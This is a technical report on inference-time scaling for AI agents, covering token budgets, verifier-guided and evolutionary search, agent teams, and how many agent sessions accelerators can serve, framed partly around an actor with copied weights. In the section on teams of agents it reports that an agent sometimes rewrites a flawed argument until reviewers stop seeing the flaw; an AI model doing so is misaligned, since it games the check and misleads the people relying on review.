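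Models often started repeating themselves before they had used their full token budget. Without feedback, this ended over 90% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where about a third of runs used the whole budget.

Continuing can also make the result worse. On HealthBench, models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a poorer one. McFadyen and colleagues also cite two 2025 studies, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* and *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, as evidence that longer runs can reduce performance.

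An operator can look for the right limit by measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI found that this cost first falls as the budget grows, because more runs reach an answer, and later rises, when much of the extra spending goes to runs where the agent has already made a fatal mistake or has no chance of solving the task. The lowest point depends on the model and the work, so finding it would take a pilot.

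### The limit set by time

A model has to finish one token before it can start the next. At 50 tokens a second, writing 10 million tokens in sequence takes 2.3 days, and writing 50 million takes more than 11 days.

Adding chips doesn't shorten a long run in proportion. An operator can split the calculation for each token among more chips, but the chips must exchange partial results many times per token, and these exchanges take up a growing share of the time as chips are added. With a thousand times more chips, an operator could run about a thousand times as many agents, but could not make one agent a thousand times faster.

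A run with a 10-million-token budget, as AISI counts tokens, usually takes much less than 2.3 days because the count includes text that the model reads. Hardware can process many input tokens at once, and a KV cache avoids most of the computation needed to reread earlier text. McFadyen and colleagues estimate that 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro use about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. If the model writes 2,000 of the tokens in each turn, a 10-million-token run has about 156 turns and 310,000 written tokens. Writing them at 50 tokens a second takes about 1.7 hours, plus the time for reading and running tools. AISI's TerminalBench runs used about 7.3 million tokens within 3.3 hours, or over 600 a second.

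For research, waiting for tools may matter more than how fast the model writes. An agent that needs the result of a six-hour experiment before choosing its next step can complete at most four such steps a day.

### One long run or several shorter ones

An operator can use a fixed token budget for one run or split it among several independent runs. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task, so their scores measure coverage. The last column shows the total budget above which the ten runs did better on average than the single run.

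| Benchmark | One run | Ten shorter runs | Ten runs do better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |

Splitting the budget helped most on the two benchmarks that consist of questions without tools. On the other three, an agent first has to explore files, write code or run calculations, and a run with too few tokens may end before this work produces a result. With AISI's full budgets, ten runs did slightly better on these too. But this assumes that the operator can tell which run succeeded, and an imperfect verifier could easily erase an advantage of 2 or 3 points.

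The newest models gained least from splitting the compute budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, although the small number of problems makes this result uncertain. Recent models are therefore likely to do their best work on difficult projects in long runs.

Splitting the tokens across parallel runs saves time. A model takes 2.3 days to write 10 million tokens in a single sequence, whereas ten parallel runs of 1 million tokens each finish in under 6 hours. The ten runs need about ten times as much serving capacity while they last, so total accelerator time is about the same. An operator with plenty of chips and an urgent problem may therefore prefer several runs even if one long run would be slightly more likely to succeed.

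## Search guided by verifiers

A single early mistake can make a long run fail. If the operator checks only the finished result, the model then has to repeat the whole job. Checking partial work as well lets the model repeat only the part that went wrong.

Suppose a project has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent and every step has to be right, the project succeeds with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If a perfect checker reviews each step and the model can retry once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1% of the time. The project then succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Retries at most double the amount of text the model generates, and on average they add only about 10%, because nine steps in ten don't need one.

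To match that 82% by repeating the whole project, with a perfect check of the final result, the operator has to allow for 14 runs. Stopping at the first success brings the average down to about 7. The difference grows quickly with the length of the project:

| Steps | Success of one unchecked run | Success with one retry per step | Whole runs needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 6 |
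| 20 | 12% | 82% | 14 |
| 40 | 1.5% | 67% | 75 |
| 80 | 0.02% | 45% | about 2,700 |

*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar difference for language models. As answers get longer, the guarantees for methods that sample whole answers can worsen exponentially, while the main term in the guarantee for step-by-step search worsens only polynomially.

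Real checkers make mistakes and take compute. If the checker in the 20-step example misses a fifth of the wrong steps, success falls from 82% to 57%, and if it misses half, to 32%. If one check takes as much compute as one step, the average compute doubles to that of 2.2 ordinary runs, and hardware that could run 30,000 unchecked agents can run about 13,600 checked ones. That is still much less compute than seven whole runs. But the checker also has to detect a mistake when it happens, and many research mistakes, such as a badly designed experiment, become apparent only several steps later.

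### Process reward models

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually by estimating the chance that the solution can still reach a right answer. To train one, Snell, Lee and colleagues (*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, 2024) had a language model complete partial solutions many times and scored each step by how often the completions reached the right answer. If 12 of 16 completions do, the reward model learns to give that step a score of about 0.75.

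The researchers had first trained a reward model on public human labels of GPT-4's solutions. It was easy to exploit, probably because their own model, Google's PaLM 2, wrote different kinds of solutions. Someone with copied weights may therefore have to train a new reward model, which takes some compute but leaves the copied weights unchanged. They could instead prompt a general language model to criticise each step in words.

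A step can score highly and still be wrong, because the usual training method can reward a flawed step that leads to the right final number. This is a serious problem for proofs but a minor one for exam questions.

### Beam search and tree search

Beam search needs a model that proposes steps, a scoring rule and two numbers: N, the number of partial solutions in play, and M, the number of continuations to draw from each survivor. Snell and colleagues' version works like this:

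1. Draw N first steps.
2. Score each partial solution with the process reward model.
3. Keep the best N/M and discard the rest.
4. Draw M next steps from each survivor, which brings the number back to N.
5. Return to the scoring step, and stop when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the model writes 16 first steps. The software keeps 4 of them, and the model continues each in 4 ways. This takes about as much text as best-of-16, but from the second step on, the model extends only the most promising partial solutions. Once the solutions are finished, the software adds up the scores of those that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

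If beam search discards the right path, it can't return to it. In a version that He and colleagues analyse, the search ranks paths by the model's own probabilities, which it estimates from samples. If the model picks the right token with probability p, the number of samples needed per step can grow with 1/p². Ignoring candidates that turn up too rarely reduces this to nearly 1/p. For p = 2%, that is a drop from 2,500 to 50, before constant factors. The improvement depends on the right path being more probable than its rivals at every stage. Otherwise, the search may discard the right path even with unlimited sampling.

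Tree search keeps the other branches available. Best-first search, for example, keeps a list of all unexplored partial solutions and repeatedly uses the model to extend the one that a scoring rule ranks highest, until it reaches a complete solution.

Monte Carlo tree search, a version of which AlphaGo Zero used, also runs until it has used up a set compute budget. In each cycle, the search starts at the problem statement and follows branches with high average scores, while giving some preference to branches it has rarely tried. It adds new steps at the end of that path, has the model finish the solution from there, scores the result and updates the averages along the path.

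### Compute-optimal allocation and later results

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared beam search with best-of-n on 500 competition problems from MATH, using compute budgets equivalent to generating up to 256 answers per problem. Beam search clearly beat best-of-n with small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. They also tried lookahead search, in which the model writes up to k further steps before the reward model scores the current one. This takes k + 1 times as much compute and generally did worse than the other methods for the same budget. The likely cause was over-optimisation against the reward model. Some top-scoring solutions ended in repetitive filler, and others had only one or two steps.

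The best method depended on how hard the question was for the model. Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five levels by the model's success rate. On the two easiest levels, larger beam-search budgets reduced accuracy. On the next two, beam search consistently beat best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much. Choosing the best method for each level, which they called compute-optimal scaling, nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-64 while generating only as much text as 16 answers.

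That fourfold saving leaves out the compute used to grade each question's difficulty, which took 2,048 answers per question, eight times the largest search budget. It also leaves out the reward model's computation, because the budgets count only generated answers.

Snell and colleagues then compared their model, given extra inference compute, with one about 14 times larger. Extra inference was often the better use of compute on easy and medium questions. The larger model did better on hard questions, and its advantage grew with the amount of inference the models had to do. But the comparison includes training compute, so the smaller model gets additional inference compute to match the larger model's extra training. If the models generate 0.16 tokens at inference for every token of pre-training, the smaller model can use about 258 times its ordinary inference compute. If they generate 22 tokens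 for every token of pre-training, it can use only about 16 times its ordinary inference compute.

Someone who already has both sets of weights doesn't have to train either model, so the fair allowance is 14 times. This is close to the case where the larger model did best, so an actor that can choose between two copied models should usually run the larger one on hard tasks.

Later work confirmed that good search can make up for a model's small size on mathematics. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model could beat a 405-billion-parameter one on MATH problems, and that the best method depended on the model, the reward model and the difficulty. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model with a process reward model roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter one on three mathematics datasets.

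The budget can also be set during sampling, which takes less compute than grading every question beforehand. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Optimality for Inference-time Scaling*, estimate the distribution of verifier scores as they sample answers. They count an answer as a success if its score reaches a chosen target, use the coverage formula to calculate the chance of at least one success, and stop once that chance is high enough. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, with a limit of 64 answers, a version of this rule that uses a small trained predictor matched the 80% accuracy of ordinary best-of-64 with 343,000 tokens per problem instead of 637,000. The rule only makes a high score likely, so it can still select a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly.

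Other results have been less favourable to search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%, beam search 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%, although both searches generated considerably more text. Best-first search scored 46%. At least one of eight sampled answers was right 79.8% of the time, so the reward model often failed to select a right answer when one was available.

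The reward model's scores were also less reliable early in a solution. Their correlation with whether the answer was right was about 0.5 near the end, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Beam search relies on those early scores, whereas the most accurate version of best-of-n used only the last one. Cinquin and colleagues studied a single pair of models, and a better reward model could change the result.

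*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that widening the beam in beam search either didn't improve accuracy or lowered it across eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters. The search ranked paths by the model's own probabilities, without a verifier. This suggests that a model's confidence is a poor substitute for a good verifier, but it isn't evidence against search that uses one.

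Reasoning models already do some checking and backtracking within a chain of thought, so an outside search probably adds less. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cautions that results are hard to compare across systems that use their token budgets differently.

### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary program search starts with a complete program and tries to improve it, so unlike beam search, it doesn't have to evaluate partial solutions. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's FunSearch and its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve.

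The operator supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is ordinary code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. The search then repeats a simple loop:

1. Pick a few high-scoring programs from a database.
2. Show them to a language model and ask for a better version.
3. Run the new program through the evaluator.
4. Store the program and its score in the database.

The loop has no natural end, so the operator stops it when the budget runs out or the best score stops rising. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, so progress accumulates in the database, which gives the model better and better examples to work from. FunSearch changes one function within a program, while AlphaEvolve can rewrite larger parts of the code.

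The evaluator can easily use more compute than the model. Testing 10,000 candidates takes one processor about a week if each test lasts a minute, and about 14 months if each lasts an hour. The operator can run the tests in parallel, but this doesn't reduce the total processor time.

Building a good evaluator also takes human work. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) reports that mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve spend considerable effort working out which problem to pose, and try smaller runs or related problems before scaling up.

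### Teams of agents

When no program can score the work, other agents can review it. In May 2026, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the AI co-mathematician, a team of agents for research mathematics. It runs on standard Gemini models without special training, so anyone with the weights of a capable model could build something similar.

The system takes a research question, goals the user has approved, and tools for searching the literature and running code. A project coordinator assigns the goals to separate workstreams. Each workstream has its own coordinator, which can call on other agents to find papers, write programs or attempt proofs. Reviewer agents then criticise the draft, and the workstream revises it until every reviewer approves. A coding agent can't declare its work finished until the tests pass and a reviewer accepts them. If a workstream can't get approval,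 it passes the problem up to the project coordinator, which can ask the user for help.

Epoch AI tested the system on Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath benchmark, without giving the developers access to the problems. The agents had 48 hours per problem and no human help. They solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, a record at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the system is based on, had scored 19%.

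It's unclear how much of this 29-point gain came from the teamwork, because Epoch AI's usual software limits tokens per problem and the AI co-mathematician had no such limit. Zheng and colleagues don't report the compute used per problem. They say only that an attempt makes about as many model and tool calls as a long AI-assisted software engineering session, and that the system probably costs more to run than those tested before it. The result therefore can't be used to calculate an inference multiplier.

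Reviewer agents sometimes contribute ideas as well as criticism. When the topologist Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem in group theory, one reviewer suggested a way to prove the result. Another round of review found a gap in the written proof. Lackenby saw how to fill it, and the system then wrote up a complete proof.

Revision can also go wrong. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that can't repair an argument occasionally rewrites it until the reviewers no longer see the flaw. In other cases, the agents never agree, and the reasoning gets worse with each round. In an earlier, simpler case, a model that Snell and colleagues had trained to revise its answers turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones, so they used voting or a verifier to choose among the drafts. A team of agents therefore needs a limit on the number of rounds and should keep its earlier drafts.

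### How well models check difficult work

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 verifiers on hard mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians graded all 1,860 steps in 200 of them. The grading took over 500 hours, or about 16 minutes per step, which shows how time-consuming it would be for people to check the work of many agents.

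Pandit and colleagues scored the verifiers by the harmonic mean of their accuracy on right and wrong cases, so random guessing scores 50. GPT-5 scored 86 at judging individual steps and 70 at finding the first error in a solution. A 72-billion-parameter process reward model scored only 37 at finding the first error, although it had reached 78 on an older, easier benchmark. The weaker verifiers passed almost every step, so a search that relies on one spends compute on checks that rarely change anything.

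Giving the verifier more time to reason helped. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort from low to high, the score for judging steps rose from 60 to 71 for the open model gpt-oss-20B, and from 61 to 75 for gpt-oss-120B. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort verdicts from gpt-oss-20B brought no meaningful improvement. They suggest that checking a proof is sequential work, so one careful reading is more useful than many hasty ones. They tested voting on only one model, but unless new evidence contradicts this result, an operator with spare compute for verification should use it on longer reasoning.

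Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This is a problem for anyone who has only one strong model and uses it both to write and to check solutions. An open model from another developer may catch some of the errors the first one misses, if it is good enough at mathematics. Still, checking was generally easier than solving. All three models that wrote solutions judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly.

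### Which research tasks suit search

Search is worthwhile when a check takes little compute compared with the work it can save, and when a high score nearly always means the result is good. AI research tasks differ widely in both respects. The compute figures in this table are rough estimates.

| Task | How to check it | Cost of one check | Main weakness | Is search likely to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
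| Making code faster | Correctness tests and a timer | Seconds to minutes | Code can pass the tests and still be wrong | Yes, even with thousands of candidates |
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker such as Lean, or reviewers | Seconds to minutes if formal, much more if not | The formal statement may not match the intended one | Yes if formal, otherwise only on a small scale |
| Improving a training method | Small training runs | Minutes to days on accelerators | Random variation, and gains that vanish at larger scale | Yes, with tens of candidates |
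| Choosing what to study | Expert opinion now, results later | Months for a real answer | No reliable score exists | Rarely |

Search guided by a verifier works best for making code faster. A timer measures each program within seconds, and evolutionary search can build on even small gains. A faster program for training or running models can also save many times the compute that a large search used. The operator still needs strict tests, because one easy way to make a program faster is to leave out something it should do.

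The operator can trust a formal proof checker almost completely, and a long formal proof often breaks into lemmas that the agents can prove one at a time. These conditions are close to those of the 20-step example. However, someone has to translate the problem into formal language first, and little AI research takes the form of theorems. For informal proofs, a few rounds of careful review are a better use of compute than a wide search.

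Small training runs give a real measurement, but they use accelerators that could otherwise run agents, and their results are noisy. If an operator tests 100 changes that make no difference, the best of them will typically look about 2.5 standard deviations better than average. It therefore makes sense to have agents discard weak ideas before training, test a few dozen of the rest, and repeat the most promising runs with different random seeds and at a larger scale.

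More search adds little when the task is to judge what is worth studying. Zheng and colleagues found that automated reviewers are good at catching algebraic slips and missing citations but can't yet judge the depth or significance of a result. A search that used their scores would tend to favour proposals that merely look impressive. A fleet can still help by writing many proposals and running pilot experiments on them, but people would have to choose among the results, and their time would limit how many proposals are worth generating.

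## How many model instances one accelerator can serve

Best-of-n, long chains of thought and search all use extra tokens, which an accelerator has to read or generate. Reading and generating tokens put different loads on the chip, and the number of sessions it can run at once depends on both loads and on how much memory is left after storing the model's weights.

For each token, a chip does about two arithmetic operations (FLOP) for each weight it uses, a multiplication and an addition. A mixture-of-experts model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, because most of them sit in separate blocks, called experts, and the model sends each token through just a few. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, at about 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. A token therefore takes about 98 billion operations,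 plus those for attention, the part of the calculation that refers back to earlier text. The chips still have to hold all 1.6 trillion weights, because the next token may need any of the experts.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

When a request arrives, the chips process all the tokens of the prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill. They fetch each weight from memory once and use it on thousands of tokens, so arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. They also save each token's intermediate values in the KV cache, so the model can generate later tokens without reprocessing the prompt.

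A model writes, or decodes, one token at a time, and the chips have to fetch weights again for each token. The limit on decoding speed is therefore memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves from memory to the arithmetic units. Suppose a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked NVIDIA GPUs, runs a single session of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each weight takes up 4 bits, fetching the active weights takes at least 43 microseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes less than a tenth of a microsecond.

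Serving software avoids most of this waste by batching, which means running many sessions in the same pass so that they share each fetched weight. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of GB200s, the GB300's predecessor. Each request has 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of output. If the chips ran at their rated speeds, Epoch AI's formula would give these results:

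| Sessions at once | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each session |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,000 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

Going from 10 sessions to 100 slows each one by only 5%, so the rack produces almost ten times as much text. Beyond about 870 sessions, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck and extra sessions only slow the others down. With 25,000-token prompts, that threshold drops to about 130 sessions.

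Real systems are slower. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated bandwidth. Each decoding step also took an extra 5 milliseconds. Accounting for these losses lowered Epoch AI's estimate for the rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens a second.

Operators can recover some speed with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total throughput by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

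### Why agents mostly reread

If the KV cache is still in memory when an agent sends its history back to the model for another turn, the chips only have to process what was added since the last turn, which is usually the output of a tool.

Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that cached prompts account for more than 85% of agent tokens. The figure comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which cites OpenRouter, a model gateway it has invested in. In the logs of a consultancy that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 96% of input was earlier conversation. At that rate the chips process only one input token in 25, so an agent's total token count greatly overstates how much computation they do.

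Caching takes up memory. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply about 35 kilobytes of cache per token, or 3.5 gigabytes for a session of 100,000 tokens. The cache has to stay in memory even while the agent waits for a tool, or the chips will have to process the text again.

### The smallest usable installation

At 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 0.8 terabytes (TB). Kimi K3, a newer open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 TB.

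NVIDIA's older H200 has 141 GB of memory and its B300 has 288 GB, according to specifications relayed by the cloud provider FPT. A server with eight H200s has about 1.13 TB, enough for DeepSeek V4 Pro but not for Kimi K3, which needs at least ten H200s and in practice two servers. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, enough to hold either model many times over. These comparisons assume 4-bit weights. At 8 bits, DeepSeek V4 Pro would also need two H200 servers.

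Memory has to hold each session's cache as well as the model's weights. Quilici and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, measured how much cache fits alongside DeepSeek V4 Pro on an eight-GPU server. It was about 22 million tokens with B200s and about 43 million with B300s, which have 50% more memory.

The cache nearly doubled because the weights take up the same 0.8 TB on both servers, leaving about 0.74 TB free on the B200s and 1.5 TB on the B300s. Both measurements work out to roughly 34 kilobytes per token. The table uses that figure to estimate how many sessions of 100,000 tokens would fit.

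| Installation | Total memory | Left after the weights | Sessions that fit | Sessions per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 H200s | 1.13 TB | 0.33 TB | 96 | 12 |
| 8 B200s | 1.54 TB | 0.74 TB | 216 | 27 |
| 8 B300s | 2.30 TB | 1.50 TB | 442 | 55 |
| GB300 rack (72 GPUs) | 20.7 TB | 19.9 TB | 5,850 | 81 |

A B300 has twice the memory of an H200 but can hold more than four times as many sessions. Quilici and colleagues ran 384 sessions at once on the B300 server, or 48 per GPU, and 91% of the input was already cached in GPU memory.

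A model that barely fits in a server's memory can serve very few agents, because it leaves little room for their sessions. Increasing the model's size by 25%, from 1.6 trillion to 2 trillion parameters, would cut the number of sessions by 60%, from 96 to about 38, because the weights would take up 1 TB of the H200 server's memory. The smaller batches would also use bandwidth less efficiently, because fewer sessions would share each fetched weight.

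An operator can move some caches to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower to reach. On the B200 server, with 196 sessions running, caches stored there supplied nearly 20% of the input. Quilici and colleagues found that H200s had to rely heavily on this memory as the number of users grew, which led to unreasonable delays.

### AgentPerf

Memory determines how many sessions fit, but not how fast they run. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, built AgentPerf, a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. The company's *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes the workload as recorded sessions in which open models worked on issues in public code repositories. Sessions run for up to 200 turns, and requests average about 27,000 input tokens. The median output is only about 150 tokens, according to the company's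 *AA-AgentPerf*. The test replaces the agents' tool calls with pauses of realistic length, typically about a second and never more than five.

At the lowest service level for DeepSeek V4 Pro, three quarters of requests must receive at least 20 tokens a second, and 95% must receive their first token within 10 seconds. The higher levels require 60 and 180 tokens a second and a faster first token. The test doubles the number of agents until the system misses a target, then narrows down the highest number the system can sustain. It allows the techniques that commercial services use, including cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate groups of chips for prefill and decode.

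Using the June 2026 results, NVIDIA reported that one GB300 GPU could serve 57.5 agents and one H200 could serve 1.4, a ratio of 41. This equals about 4,100 agents per GB300 rack and 11 per H200 server. The exact speed is uncertain because NVIDIA gives the lowest service level as 30 tokens a second, not 20.

NVIDIA reported 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a ratio of about 24. The ratio per GPU is larger because a GB300 uses about 1.7 times as much power as an H200. Artificial Analysis measured the power of the GPUs alone, so a data centre that also powers networking and cooling would serve fewer agents per megawatt.

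The comparison probably overstates the GB300's advantage, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and warned that it might have more room for improvement. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* shows that the benchmark now plots total throughput against speed instead of counting agents, so the June figures remain the most direct public estimate of agents per chip.

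### Why estimates of the gap differ

A GB300 has only about 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of an H200 and twice the memory, so these differences alone don't explain a ratio of 41. Much of it probably comes from the speed requirement and from the way a rack shares its work. The 72 GPUs in a rack can split the fetching of one set of weights, so each has to fetch about 11 gigabytes per step, compared with 100 gigabytes in an eight-GPU server.

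A rough calculation gives the number of agents a GB300 rack can serve at 30 tokens a second each. If the rack writes one token per agent in each step, a step can take up to 33 milliseconds. With Epoch AI's corrections, the fixed delay and fetching every weight take about 10 milliseconds. In the remaining 23 or so, the rack can read the caches of about 4,500 agents with 27,000 tokens each, or 62 agents per GPU.

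An H200 server would need about 70 milliseconds just to read all the weights from memory. It can meet the target only with a batch so small that most experts go unused in each step. If each token uses a random 3% of the weights, the server can run at most about 16 agents, or 2 per GPU.

These results are close to the reported 57.5 and 1.4, but this is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out prefill, speculative decoding and the time agents spend waiting for tools. It also assumes the model reads its whole cache at every step.

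The same calculation suggests that the gap shrinks when agents work more slowly. At 10 tokens a second, an H200 could serve about 40 agents and a GB300 about 240, or six times as many. Public tests haven't confirmed this, but it would make older chips much more useful to an operator whose agents can take three times as long to write.

Other benchmarks give different ratios. SemiAnalysis' AgentX replays 393 recorded Claude Code sessions with much longer contexts than AgentPerf's. The median input in the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs was 88,000 tokens. NVIDIA claims that on AgentX the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the H200's throughput per megawatt with DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times with Kimi K3. The gap should be larger for Kimi K3, because the model is too big for one H200 server and because Quilici and colleagues note that engineers have done little to optimise it for chips of that generation.

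SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* implies a per-chip gap of 43 to about 169 times, depending on the speed each user receives. But it lists the same H200 throughput, 70 tokens a second per chip, at every speed, so the range may rest on a single H200 measurement.

In Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, the GB300 is reportedly only about 8 times ahead of the H200, and real throughput on one model was reportedly about half of what a calculation had predicted. An average across several speeds or models could easily be far below AgentPerf's ratio, which depends on one large model and one speed requirement. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, from the same index, that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6 times. Counting hardware in H100-equivalents, which reflect only computing speed, would have missed much of the growth in inference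 capacity.

Throughput figures also need care because benchmarks count tokens differently. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* gives 82,770 tokens a second per GB300 when each user receives 103 tokens a second. If the chip had generated all of those tokens, it would have served about 800 users at once, so the total must be mostly input, much of it cached. Speed has a large effect here too, with throughput per chip falling to 6,029 tokens a second when each user receives 234.

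A reasonable estimate for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro is 50 to 60 agents per GB300, at 20 to 30 tokens a second and an average context of 27,000 tokens. If the caches limit the number of agents, contexts of 88,000 tokens would reduce it to about 18. The H200 estimate is much less certain because AgentPerf gives 1.4 agents per chip, while an eightfold gap between the GB300 and the H200 would imply about 7.

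### How each method loads the hardware

These figures are for ordinary agents, and inference-time scaling changes the load. Parallel samples are the easiest to serve because they start from the same prompt, so the chips can process it and store its cache once. For example, a prompt of 27,000 tokens and 64 answers of 2,000 tokens each need cache space for 155,000 tokens in total, compared with 1.86 million for 64 unrelated sessions of the same length.

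The samples also fill up a batch, which takes little extra time on a lightly loaded system but takes capacity away from other agents on a full one. Agents that attempt the same task in parallel save less by sharing a prompt, because each soon adds its own tool output to it.

Long chains of thought enlarge the cache. When a session grows from 20,000 tokens to 200,000, its cache takes up ten times as much memory, and in most models the chips also read about ten times as much cached data for each new token. A system limited by its caches can then serve only a tenth as many sessions.

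Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200s and GB300s sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It assumes that the chips process every prompt from scratch, so agents that reuse their caches should lose less throughput. Context compaction also reduces the loss, as do models designed to store less. Qwen3.5, for example, replaces ordinary attention in many of its layers with a mechanism whose memory use stays constant as the text grows.

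During search, agents often wait for a verifier. While a test suite runs, an agent generates no tokens, but its cache still takes up memory. Other sessions can use the chips in the meantime if their caches also fit in memory. AgentPerf's pauses are too short to show what happens when an agent waits an hour for an experiment.

If a model instance has to wait an hour, deleting its cache makes more sense than keeping it. Keeping 100,000 tokens in memory takes up about one eightieth of a GB300's cache space, so an hour of storage is equivalent to using the whole GPU for 45 seconds. Rereading the text afterwards would take only a few seconds of one GPU's time.

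In beam search, the software has to score every branch of a step before the model can continue any of them, so slow branches hold up the rest. A verifier that is itself a model also needs memory for its weights. A 72-billion-parameter reward model takes up 36 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, about a quarter of an H200's memory.

Reviewer agents can share the main model's weights, but each starts with a new context that the chips have to process from scratch. Quilici and colleagues warn that a burst of these sub-agents can push the main agent's cache out of memory if the serving software handles it badly.

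### Closed models and unfamiliar weights

All these estimates come from open models, whose developers publish their designs. Epoch AI says it knows little about the architecture of closed frontier models. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as a stand-in for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5, which they believe have a similar number of parameters, but that parameter count is an outside estimate.

Even a correct total parameter count would leave the number of active parameters and the size of the cache unknown. With 200 billion active parameters instead of 50 billion, each token would take about four times as much arithmetic. If the cache took up twice as much memory per token, a system limited by its caches could serve half as many agents. Estimates for closed models could be several times too high or too low. An actor with the weights could work out their size directly, so this uncertainty mainly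 affects outsiders trying to estimate what the actor could do.

Getting the model to run well would be a different problem for the actor. Serving software has to match the model's design and the chips it runs on, and good performance takes a lot of tuning. Artificial Analysis saw serving set-ups for DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. Quilici and colleagues describe one scheduling change that raised its output by 141%, although the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

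Engineers from chip makers and open-source projects did much of this work together, on models that anyone could download. An actor with closed weights could reuse their general-purpose software but would have to do the model-specific tuning itself. It might also lack a matching draft model for speculative decoding. Without that technique, its throughput could be little more than half as high.

Bugs in serving software can also make a model less accurate without slowing it down. In one long-context test that Quilici and colleagues describe, a model retrieved the right information in only 2 of 128 cases because the software had put parts of the cache in the wrong place. After engineers fixed the bug, the model succeeded in all 128. A speed test would not have caught this, so anyone running unfamiliar weights would also need to check answer quality.

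## How many tokens AI research work consumes

Benchmarks such as AgentPerf measure how many agents a chip can serve, but not how much agent time research takes or how often agents have to repeat failed work. The best public evidence on both comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measure how their own staff use agents. OpenAI reports dollars and running time, and Anthropic reports numbers of agents, so converting either to tokens requires assumptions.

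### Spending by OpenAI's researchers

In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used over $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. The company calculated these figures at API prices, which outside customers pay when their software calls its models. The figures cover most but not all agent use, and OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

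Spending then rose quickly. The September figures below come from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), and the October figures come from OpenAI's November update.

| Daily use per researcher, at API prices | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
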